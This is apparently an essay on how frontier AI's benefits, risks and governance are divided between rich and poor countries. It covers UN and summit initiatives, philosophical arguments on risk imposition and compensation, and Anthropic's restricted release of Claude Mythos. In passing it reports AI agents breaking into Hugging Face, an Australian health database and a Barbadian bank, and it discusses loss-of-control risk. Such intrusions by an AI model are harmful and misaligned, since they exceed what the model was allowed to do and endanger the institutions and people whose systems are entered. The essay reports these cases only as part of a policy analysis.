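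Kerry is right that somebody had to begin, and a treaty among 193 countries would have taken years. But if the countries most advanced in AI had led, the leading group would have included China and not Italy. The World Bank then classed only one of his 19 countries, Rwanda, as low-income. Guests at a G7 summit also have much less influence than members over what the members agree.

He also conflates the ability to act with the need to act. The United States can do more about frontier AI than Malawi can, because the companies are American. But if a model could escape control and kill people everywhere, Malawians would need protection as much as Americans. Malawi was absent in 2023 because the leaders acted first, but that doesn't explain why it should have no part in later decisions.

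As evidence that small groups get results quickly, Kerry cited the EU's AI law, a Canadian bill, President Biden's executive order and an international scientific report on AI safety. Only the EU law and the report survived. Within five months of his commentary, Donald Trump had revoked the order and the Canadian bill had died with the parliamentary session.

### Attending, influencing and stopping

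A poor country could have a say over frontier AI by attending the meetings where decisions are made, by persuading the decision-makers to require safeguards, or by holding a formal right to veto a project. Only the veto would let it stop a dangerous project, though safeguards might still save lives.

Governments can take part in decisions about AI by attending a meeting, influencing the text it produces, or having the power to stop a company's project. The advisory body mostly counted endorsements of texts, and a government can endorse a text that others wrote.

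### More seats at the table

Participation in AI summits has grown. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). Only 75 countries had been parties to any of the advisory body's seven initiatives, so at least 11 of the signatories were among the 118 that had joined none.

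New Delhi hosted the first of these summits in the Global South. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said there that "a handful of countries" could not decide the future of AI, according to UN India (2026). The summit's declaration received 86 signatures, but it contained no concrete commitment to regulate AI, and critics found it too generic to protect anyone. The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027.

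Since the Bletchley summit, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. When the institutes formed an international network in November 2024, Kenya was the only African member and the only member from the World Bank's two lowest income groups. A government with an institute can learn things about a model that other governments can't, but the institutes have mostly depended on companies to let them test models before release.

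The UN's two new bodies are open to many more countries. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members, including Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, began a three-year term in February 2026. The panel published a preliminary report in time for a UN meeting in July. It found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, most voluntary and many run by the companies, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). In September the panel published an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A foreign ministry with no AI specialists can use this work in negotiations, but the panel can't order a company to do anything.

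The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never been in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That figure can't be literally true, because it would leave only about 82 countries that had, and 86 had signed the New Delhi declaration five months earlier. He presumably meant a narrower set of talks. Still, the meeting brought in governments that the earlier initiatives had left out.

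Costa Rica, a small country, also influenced the discussion there by suggesting that countries aim for a minimum level of compatibility between their AI rules by 2027. Chatham House thinks shared definitions, comparable risk categories and common incident reports could provide it. A proposal from the meeting, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", would connect existing initiatives. Chatham House supports the idea but says such a dialogue cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. The next Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor could give it less attention.

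### What developing countries ask for

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The speakers wanted quite different things, as Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, found when they collected statements from governments outside the West and China:

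| Country | What its government asked for or argued |
| --- | --- |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape |
| DR Congo | A UN fund to build up countries' ability to use AI |
| South Africa | An African stake in writing the rules |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, training and affordable access |
| Turkey | A UN convention on AI |
| Pakistan | Care that slowing frontier AI does not become "a new form of gatekeeping" |
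| Nigeria | No surrender of its technological future to "paranoia" |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance, and limited liability for companies that operate AI agents |

Most of these governments want more access to AI, more influence over the rules, or both. Few put preventing catastrophe first. Kerry wrote in 2024 that many UN members care more about the benefits of AI than about safety. So giving poor countries more say might not make the rules on frontier AI stricter or slow its development. Nigeria and Argentina might even vote to loosen the rules.

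A government can also gain a say over AI without its people gaining one, as would happen if North Korea's government gained influence. In November 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian resolution that called for wider access to AI in developing countries and opposed its monopolisation by a few states and companies. The co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

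The committee vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat, told the state news agency that countries unwilling to take dictation from a few states and corporations had supported the resolution. But the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members, so at least 50 of them did not vote for it. The full Assembly is due to consider the resolution in December. The vote shows that a majority can approve a text over Western opposition, but General Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding.

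The Security Council can make binding decisions. Its session on 23 September, at which Altman and Amodei spoke, was its first devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Pakistan hold elected seats on the Council, so they were entitled to attend and would have had a vote on any resolution, but the United States and China can each veto resolutions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the session that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CNews reports that China called for limits on AI and close cooperation.

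On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, even though Australia is rich and a US ally.

### Bridgetown and the kill switch

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, went further than most by asking for power as well as influence. She and Guterres hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Asked about an AI agent breaking into a Barbadian bank, she agreed that the company behind it should pay. She also agreed that Barbados should have a "kill switch" to stop using a company's models in a crisis, and wanted this to be "a condition of the sale".

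A kill switch would let Barbados shut off a model that started giving dangerous advice in its hospitals, but it would not give the country control over how the company develops AI. The company could still train a more dangerous model, and the switch would not stop an agent that attacks a Barbadian bank from a data centre in Virginia. Barbados would also need enough bargaining power to get the switch into the contract, which may be hard for a country of fewer than 300,000 people. Malawi has many more people but would have even less to bargain with, because it is a low-income country and Barbados is a high-income one.

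French president Emmanuel Macron had a related idea that might have more effect. He told the summit that companies should have to agree to a set of security principles before they can sell in a country's market. A threat of exclusion from the whole EU market would be serious, and might lead a company to change how it builds its models. By late November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported Macron's Paris Call for AI Security.

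At the end of the summit, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include independent oversight and shared approaches to testing and independently evaluating advanced models. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have some computing power.

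Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He pointed to a separate appeal by Finland and Norway for tests before release, independent evaluation and a possible international institution. Twenty-two leaders supported that appeal at its launch in September, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by 20 November.

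Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the hosts' declaration included no firm promises of money. Guterres hopes for about $3 billion in initial pledges to a fund for AI in developing countries, but the declaration named no donors. The newspaper also found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the plan.

### Where the decisions are made

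For now, the companies that develop frontier AI make most of the important decisions about it. They choose what to train, how to test it and whom to sell it to. Anthropic, for example, limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. Their boards can also cancel a training run without anyone else's approval.

The US government could pass laws to restrain frontier AI companies, but has so far mostly asked for promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. No other government was a party to it, although these companies' models will be used, and could do harm, all over the world.

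The Chinese government has similar power over companies in China. A few other places, none of them poor, could slow frontier AI by withholding something it needs. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits.

In September Trump and Xi Jinping, whose governments have the most power over AI companies, agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and who will answer the call. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks that anything like an arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The US Treasury secretary said the two presidents agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's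 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this.

The channel could also benefit countries outside it, because a war that started over a misunderstood cyberattack would hurt them too. But it would not help a government that an AI agent had attacked, and that government might not even know what had happened. Gill cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six.

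### What excluded countries could do

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) disputes the assumption that countries in the Global South can play only a marginal role in preventing an AI catastrophe. It argues that some of them could matter in four ways, and enough has happened since to test each one.

One way a country can gain a say over frontier AI is to host a supercomputer or data centre that can train highly capable models, because it can regulate what happens there. Abungu and colleagues noted that India had four of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2023, that Amazon and Microsoft planned data centres of more than a gigawatt there, and that companies already ran data centres in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. They used an estimate that a data centre needed at least 10 megawatts to host a computer for training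 the most capable models, and they thought many data centres in the Global South were big enough.

The ten-megawatt threshold is now far too low, because that much power can run only about 7,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of the number in xAI's Colossus. The larger sites planned for India could still matter. But a company that dislikes a host country's rules can usually train its model elsewhere, so the host can keep a dangerous project out of the country but may not be able to stop it.

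Abungu and colleagues also thought countries like India were unlikely to lose access to the most powerful chips. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. India is not on the list, but the paper had named all five countries as hosts of data centres. The rule does not ban exports, and it is meant to keep Chinese companies from using American chips abroad. But hosting data centres gives a country little leverage if another government decides whether it gets the chips. The rule also exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, so the five countries may come to depend even more on American operators.

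The second way for developing countries to have a say is through the people who rate a model's answers during training, many of whom live in those countries. If developers depend on this work, a government could allow it only on condition that they meet safety requirements. Kenya is the obvious test case, and the results so far are poor. Its courts and parliament have spent years on pay, trauma and liability, but have not tried to influence what the models can do. When Meta ended its contract with Sama, more than a thousand Kenyans lost their jobs, and Meta continued without them. Developers also rely less on human raters than they did in 2023, because they now train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check.

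The third way is through open models. Abungu and colleagues worried that somebody in the Global South might train an open model further and make it more dangerous, in which case that country's laws would matter. That remains possible, since companies, particularly Chinese ones, have kept releasing strong open models. But this makes a country important mainly as a place where something could go wrong. A good law in Nigeria might stop a Nigerian group from misusing a model, but it would not give Nigeria any say over whether a company in Hangzhou releases it.

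The fourth way is through international rules, which developing countries have influenced before. The paper gives climate change and patents as examples. During the AIDS crisis, developing countries argued that public health mattered more than patents, and in 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization declared that its patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting health.

Developing countries had something to bargain with in both cases. India could make cheap copies of patented drugs, so drug companies had a reason to want a deal. Rich countries could not limit global warming if China and India kept burning more coal. OpenAI does not need anything comparable from Malawi. The Congolese and South African governments mentioned their minerals when they spoke about AI at the UN in September, which suggests they are looking for a bargaining chip. But Congo's government does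 not control all of the country's mines, and little of its cobalt goes into AI hardware.

Abungu and colleagues also warned that international safety rules could become harder to agree on if developing countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial for their development, much as the belief that cutting emissions would hold back growth had affected climate talks. Nigeria's speech in September comes close to what they feared. Pakistan's was more encouraging, because Pakistan took the calls for a slower pace seriously and objected only to letting a few countries or companies control access. Governments that want safety rules could probably win Pakistan's support by offering access in return.

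The paper's main examples of influential countries are India, Singapore and Brazil, of which only India is poor by the World Bank's classification. The best hope for countries such as Malawi is a coalition with a larger country whose market AI companies want. India is the obvious candidate because it has hundreds of millions of internet users. But its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly that each nation has a right to develop its own models, so India may prefer to use its influence to get chips for itself.

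## What makes the distribution unjust

Having no influence over something is not always unjust. Malawi has no say over which films Hollywood makes, and few Malawians would call that unjust. Someone who thinks frontier AI is different has to explain whether the injustice lies in who benefits, who faces the risks or who decides.

### A claim to the benefits

The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a broad version of the complaint about benefits in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They argue that advanced technology belongs to the world, in the sense that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from it, and not just to have an opportunity to benefit. They start with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept the design secret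 for generations to protect their business. When a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt in 1959, the company let other carmakers use it without paying royalties.

They give five arguments, and admit limits to each.

**Human rights.** People have rights to basics such as food, health care and schooling. If a technology is the only way to provide these, or the best feasible way, the people who control it may have a duty to share it. That duty falls first on a person's own state. If the state fails, it passes to others who can help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary to meet most basic needs. Under this argument, someone who already has a minimally decent life also has no further claim. The argument might support an AI tool for a Malawian clinic that has no doctor, but not an equal share of OpenAI's revenue.

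Under the principle of beneficence, you ought to do something extraordinarily good if you can do it at little cost to yourself. This duty has no upper limit, but frontier AI is very expensive to build, so it may not meet the condition of little cost. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should compare the cost with the good the AI could do, though they accept that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too. A bigger problem for step 4 of the argument is that a company can be ungenerous, even wrongly so, without treating anyone unjustly.

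**Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, luckier people should help correct the unfairness. On this view, they should share technology and not simply money, partly because technology shapes what people can do later and partly because rich countries are not transferring enough money. But some philosophers deny that people have a duty to correct bad luck they did not cause.

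One argument that the distribution is unjust is that AI companies build on shared knowledge, including centuries of mathematics and vast amounts of public text. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively receive a public benefit need not pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies are hardly passive, since they collect this material on an industrial scale and make money from it. They add that miners, teachers and taxpayers around the world support the industry today. Some people, such as a fisherman on a remote island, may have contributed nothing, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think nobody could trace every contribution, so the best practical course is to benefit everyone.

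This reply is weaker than it looks. Some contributions are easy to trace, and the Kenyans who labelled data for ChatGPT have a better claim than the fisherman. Most of the training text came from richer countries, so a scheme that paid people in proportion to their contributions might send more money to Canada than to Chad.

The rules of world trade and finance shape the lives of people who never agreed to them, and countries can punish others that break them. Many philosophers conclude that the system must therefore be fair to everyone in it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think it is plainly unfair, citing trade rules that shelter industries in rich countries. If so, people who profit from the system, including those who build AI, share a responsibility to fix it. This argument comes closest to showing an injustice, but it depends on disputed claims about how much such rules cause poverty and whether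 the standards of justice that apply within a country also apply across borders.

A reader who rejects one or two of these arguments can still accept the conclusion, because the others fill the gaps. But the conclusion is modest. It rules out inventors keeping all the benefits, though they may keep more than others. It does not set how much anyone should get, and ordinary sales can satisfy it if the price does not shut people out. A free chatbot may therefore partly meet a Lagos shopkeeper's claim to a share of the benefits, but it does nothing directly for the roughly three-quarters of people in low-income countries who are offline.

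Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also treat the claim to benefit from the technology as separate from a right to help govern it and from measures to control its risks, though they think both are probably justified. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which builds frontier AI. The claim he defends could cost the company a lot of money, but it would not give outsiders a vote on what the company builds.

### Why nobody can forbid all risk

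The complaint that frontier AI endangers people in poor countries has to allow for the risks that people routinely impose on one another. Nozick asked whether imposing even a slight risk of a rights-violating harm is itself a violation of rights. If it is, nobody may drive through a town, because driving might injure someone who lives there.

Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that requiring consent would also prevent almost all activity, since you could veto my driving and I could veto your coal fire. Exempting risks below some fixed probability is hard to justify too. People who believe in strict rights think that stealing even a penny violates those rights, so they have no obvious reason to ignore a small risk.

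Hansson objects to adding up the benefits and risks and allowing whatever does more good than harm, because this leaves out who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. A factory in Sweden might benefit Swedes as a whole more than its pollution harms them, while the people next door bear all the danger and get little of the money.

He therefore begins with a right not to be put at risk by others, and looks for the conditions that override it. If each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, all traffic would stop, because a stranger's driving is of no use to her. But she gains if everyone, including her, may drive. People can also exchange different risks. You might breathe the fumes from a factory whose product I use, while I breathe the fumes from one whose product you use.

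Such an exchange could still be very lopsided. Hansson imagines a society in which the lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. So he adds a fairness requirement that someone may expose a person to a risk only if the exposure is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Frontier AI seems to fail this test for many people in poor countries. Malawi does not expose Americans to any danger comparable to the risks that American frontier AI poses to Malawians. Malawians are free to build frontier AI themselves, but that freedom is of little use without compute, whereas a right to drive is useful to anyone who can get a car.

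An AI company could reply that the relevant system is modern technology as a whole, which has given Malawians vaccines and fertiliser. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and does not settle how much the system includes or what makes it equitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007, revised 2022) presents this kind of exchange as only part of a solution. But the company would at least have to justify endangering this particular Malawian, and showing that the world gains on average would not be enough.

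Knutsson (2025) writes in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that imposing a risk is worse if the exposed person has no say, if somebody else gets the benefit, and especially if the person who decides is the one who benefits. The kind of benefit also matters. Driving a little too fast may be justified to get an injured stranger to hospital, but not just to give someone a more intense pleasure. By this standard, a company has a better excuse for taking risks to cure malaria than to entertain rich people, though the standard is hard to apply when the same AI model may do both.

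### A rich country and a poor one

Suppose a rich country gains 10 if AI goes well and a poor country gains 1, and that each loses 100 in a catastrophe. To keep the sums simple, treat the gain as certain and subtract the loss multiplied by its probability:

| Chance of catastrophe | Rich country | Poor country | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | +9.5 | +0.5 | +10 |
| 3% | +7 | −2 | +5 |
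| 5% | +5 | −4 | +1 |
| 8% | +2 | −7 | −5 |
| 12% | −2 | −11 | −13 |

The rich country expects a net gain at any risk of catastrophe below 10 percent, and the poor one only below 1 percent. Between those figures, the rich country is taking a gamble that, on average, benefits it and leaves the poor one worse off. The danger can therefore be unfair even though both countries would lose the same amount in a catastrophe.

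Benefit sharing could fix part of this. At a risk of 3 percent, the rich country could give the poor country 3 of its 10. The rich country would then expect a net gain of 4 and the poor country a net gain of 1. Transfers can leave both countries better off at any risk below 5.5 percent. Above that, the two together expect to lose, so no division of the gains could help both unless the risk fell. At 0.5 percent, both countries expect to gain even without a transfer, but one could still ask whether 9.5 against 0.5 is a fair division.

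The result depends on invented numbers. If AI brings poor countries the medical progress that Amodei expects, the poor country might gain 20 and the rich one 10. A rich country that stopped development at a risk of 15 percent would then avoid a net loss for itself by denying the poor country a net gain. The example also assumes that both countries would lose equally, and some economic models imply that poorer people can rationally accept more risk. Finally, the figures are averages, and a farmer who gains nothing from AI is worse off at any risk above zero, regardless of his country's GDP.

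### Comparing complaints one person at a time

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of rules that allowed it. You compare the strongest individual complaint on each side, without adding complaints together, so saving one life comes before preventing any number of headaches.

Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Some consider each person's prospects before anything happens (the ex ante view), while others consider the harm that someone or other can be expected to suffer (the ex post view). *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) illustrates the difference with air travel. In the example, ten million people never fly but live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling debris. The ex ante view allows flying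 because each person's risk is tiny. But about ten people will be hurt, and losing an arm is much worse than missing a holiday, so the ex post view seems to forbid it.

The ex ante view has a surprising result for rich and poor. Take one rich person and four poor people, roughly the world's proportions if "poor" means the whole Global South, and give each of them the gains and losses from the example above:

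| Rule | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- |
| The rich person decides alone | 10% |
| Compare the strongest complaints about prospects | 5.5% |
| Add up everyone's gains and losses | 2.8% |
| Everyone must come out ahead | 1% |

At a risk of 4 percent, each poor person has an expected loss of 3, while banning AI would deprive the rich person of an expected gain of 6. The rich person therefore has the strongest complaint, so the ex ante view permits AI even though the group as a whole has an expected loss. Refusing to add up complaints usually protects a single person whose loss would benefit many others, but here it favors the only person who gains, at the expense of everyone else.

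One could also ask what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the best average, which gives 2.8 percent. The philosopher John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, which gives 1 percent if we judge a position by its prospects. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real people know who they are, and the thought experiment gives little guidance about the risks they face.

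The ex ante view can also reward ignorance. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) considers a million children with a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would cure 999,000 but do nothing for the 1,000 with a certain genetic trait, who would die. If doctors know which children have the trait, the ex ante view forbids the second vaccine, because those children have no chance of surviving. If a computer failure has wiped the names, the view allows it, because each child now has a 99.9 percent chance of being cured. Rüger thinks losing the names can't make a moral difference, since 1,000 children die from the second choice either way. By the same reasoning, an AI company shouldn't find it easier to justify a risk just because nobody has worked out which countries would suffer most.

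The ex post view also fits extinction badly. Endörfer counts a harm in full only if somebody is almost certain to suffer it. Falling debris meets that condition because the risks to different people are largely independent. In an extinction everyone dies together, so if the risk is 1 percent, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody is harmed. The view might therefore discount the risk of extinction, even though it is strict enough to ground aeroplanes.

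Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. This seems closer to the complaint about AI, because a Malawian could object to living with the risk of a catastrophe even if it never happened.

### Why compensation fails

Compensation is a large part of what justifies risks in everyday cases. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when a piece of a passing aeroplane hits him. The philosopher Rahul Kumar defends air travel provided that airlines take due care and people like Jeb can claim compensation. Endörfer agrees that Jeb should get it, but argues that the ex ante view can't explain why. If Jeb's complaint before the accident was only one-millionth as strong as a complaint about losing an arm for certain, the view seems to justify only a tiny payment.

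If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay compensation, receive it or order it. Even if most people survived a disaster, the company responsible could owe more than it can afford. At $1 million for each death, it would owe $1 trillion for a million deaths, many times what OpenAI earns in a year. Compensation can help an injured farmer live with one arm. It can't help a farmer who has died, although it may help her children.

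A company could pay people in advance for bearing the risk, as in the two-country example. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention such payments as another possible reason for sharing benefits, but don't develop the idea. If people cannot refuse the payment, receiving it does not mean they consented to the risk. If they can refuse, the poorest might still accept very little because they need the money, so the amount would partly reflect their poverty.

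### A say for everyone affected

Advance payment would also leave open who estimates the risk. In the two-country example, a company that honestly estimates the risk at 0.5 percent will think everyone benefits, but if the true figure is 3 percent, the poor country loses. Nobody knows the true figure, so it matters a great deal whose estimate is used, and at present it is mostly that of the companies with the most to gain.

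The all-affected principle holds that everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle gives a reason to object even if the company's estimate is right. On this view, limiting that say to people in one country is arbitrary when the consequences cross its border.

A well-known difficulty with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is that nobody can tell who will be affected until they know what the decision will be. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle therefore has to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Taken literally, this gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. That would be absurd for most decisions, but it is less absurd for a project that could kill everybody, because everyone in the world might be affected.

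It is also doubtful that being affected by a decision is enough to give someone a right to a say in it. Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. She has a right to decide for herself. An AI company could claim the same right over how it uses its own computers and staff. The comparison fails where lives are at stake, because a Malawian has a right not to be killed, while a rejected suitor had no right to the marriage. It works better for a company's choice of which language to add to its chatbot next.

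Some democratic theorists prefer a narrower rule, which gives a say only to people subject to a government's laws. A Malawian would then have no claim to a say in how America regulates AI. Defenders of this rule can still think that America should protect her, just as a driver should avoid hitting pedestrians who have no vote on the speed limit. They would object to the risk America imposes on her, not to her exclusion from the decision.

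People who accept the all-affected principle still have to decide how much say each person gets. If votes were weighted by each person's stake, everyone alive would have a roughly equal vote on extinction risks, and India and China would together have about a third of the votes. The weights would be quite different in a vote on who should own the chips. Future generations could not vote, although extinction would prevent their existence. A fair vote could still approve a dangerous project, as it did for the village below the dam.

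### Whether states already have a legal duty

Poor countries might be in a stronger position if existing law supported them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that it does, and that states are already obliged to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They argue that the principle now extends beyond the environment, since treaties on chemicals and biotechnology also use it to protect health. If it is a general principle of international law, they argue, it should cover AI, where scientists disagree about whether a threat of extinction exists at all. They combine the principle with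 the human right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. In their view, a government that waits for proof that AI could cause extinction is failing in that duty.

The precautionary principle has an uncertain legal basis. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that in general international law it applies only to the environment. Critics also say that the principle forbids both action and inaction. Delaying AI that could develop new medicines, for example, might also cause deaths.

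Malawians would also have difficulty relying on human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights commits a state to protecting people in its territory and under its jurisdiction. The UN committee that monitors the treaty reads this as covering foreseeable threats to life abroad, including threats from companies, but the United States has long resisted applying the treaty outside its territory, and China has signed it but not ratified it. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so Malawi could not simply sue them there. If states do have a duty to protect people abroad, it covers Danes as much as Malawians. It would make failing to regulate AI unlawful, but it would not make the unequal distribution of gains any more unjust.

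A legal argument can be useful without a binding judgment. Vanuatu, a small island state, led the campaign that persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice about climate change. In July 2025 the court advised that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that those who breach it may owe reparations. The Assembly could ask a similar question about AI.

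### How far the climate comparison goes

The distribution of benefits and risks from frontier AI resembles that of climate change. Rich countries got much of the benefit from burning fossil fuels, while people who burned very little suffer droughts and floods. If frontier AI goes wrong, people who gained little from it will also suffer. In both cases, the harm crosses borders without the consent of the people it affects.

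In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, McLaughlin (2024) observes that philosophers of climate justice argue about historical blame and global redistribution, while scholars of existential risk often avoid blame because they want support from all political sides. He adds that extinction rarely appears in theories of climate justice because philosophers usually assume a limit on warming that avoids the worst outcomes, and then ask how to share the burden of staying within it.

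Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to define acceptable risk as an unanswered question. Scientists can measure a country's emissions and estimate the warming they cause, but they can't yet measure how much a particular training run adds to the chance of a catastrophe. This makes it much harder to say how much each company owes.

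The harms from climate change and AI also differ. Climate change is already happening, and rich countries can usually protect themselves from it better than poor ones can. A survivor of a flood in Malawi can receive money to rebuild her house, but human extinction caused by AI would leave no one to blame or repay. The comparison with climate change therefore fits smaller AI disasters better, because they might also hit poor countries harder and leave survivors with claims to compensation.

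The comparison with carbon emissions does not hold for dividing up what is allowed. A poor country can reasonably ask for a larger share of the remaining emissions budget, because burning some coal would help its people and the world could stay within the limit if others burned less. But if one careless AI developer could kill everyone, giving Malawi a share of the right to take that risk would not make Malawians any safer.

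## What safety measures cost and give poor countries

If a careless AI developer could kill everyone, Malawians have good reason to want developers to be more careful. But safety measures also have drawbacks, some of which affect people outside the countries that adopt them. For example, a company can limit its most dangerous model to selected customers, a government can restrict exports, and a pause in development would delay new medicines as well as new risks.

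### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public, because it feared that criminals would use the model's hacking skills for large attacks. Instead, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first partners. Roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

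On 2 June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic did not name the countries, but Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* lists 14, citing the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Of the 14, only India isn't a high-income country, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

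The British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model by then, and Anthropic had offered the EU access to it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published the day after the expansion, warned that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity.

Access has widened since then. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards against hacking, to the general public. Existing Mythos users got a stronger version, Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using both models, but it lifted the ban at the end of the month. In August Anthropic gave more defenders access to Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities, partly through security companies' products, and set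 up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). A later version, Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted cybersecurity defenders and life scientists.

### Who gains from restricted access

Giving defenders a model first lets them repair some software flaws before attackers have a similar tool. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares this restriction to quarantine in a pandemic. AI now finds flaws faster than people can fix them, because a programmer has to check that each fix doesn't break something else. Going by past trends, models that anyone can download are about eight months behind the best ones, so a head start that began in April would last until about December.

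Some of the protection reaches people who never use Mythos. When a partner fixes a flaw in a web browser, a Malawian who installs the update is safer too. Swift, the network banks use to send payments abroad, was reportedly among the organisations admitted in June. But once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what the flaw was, so a clinic that updates late may be in more danger than it was before the fix.

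Local software gets much less help. Anthropic estimates that, for most of its partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but Malawi has only about a fifth that many people, so even an attack on its entire government would affect fewer. If Malawi's health ministry had its own patient database, it would have to find the flaws without Mythos, and it would get no head start before criminals had a comparable model.

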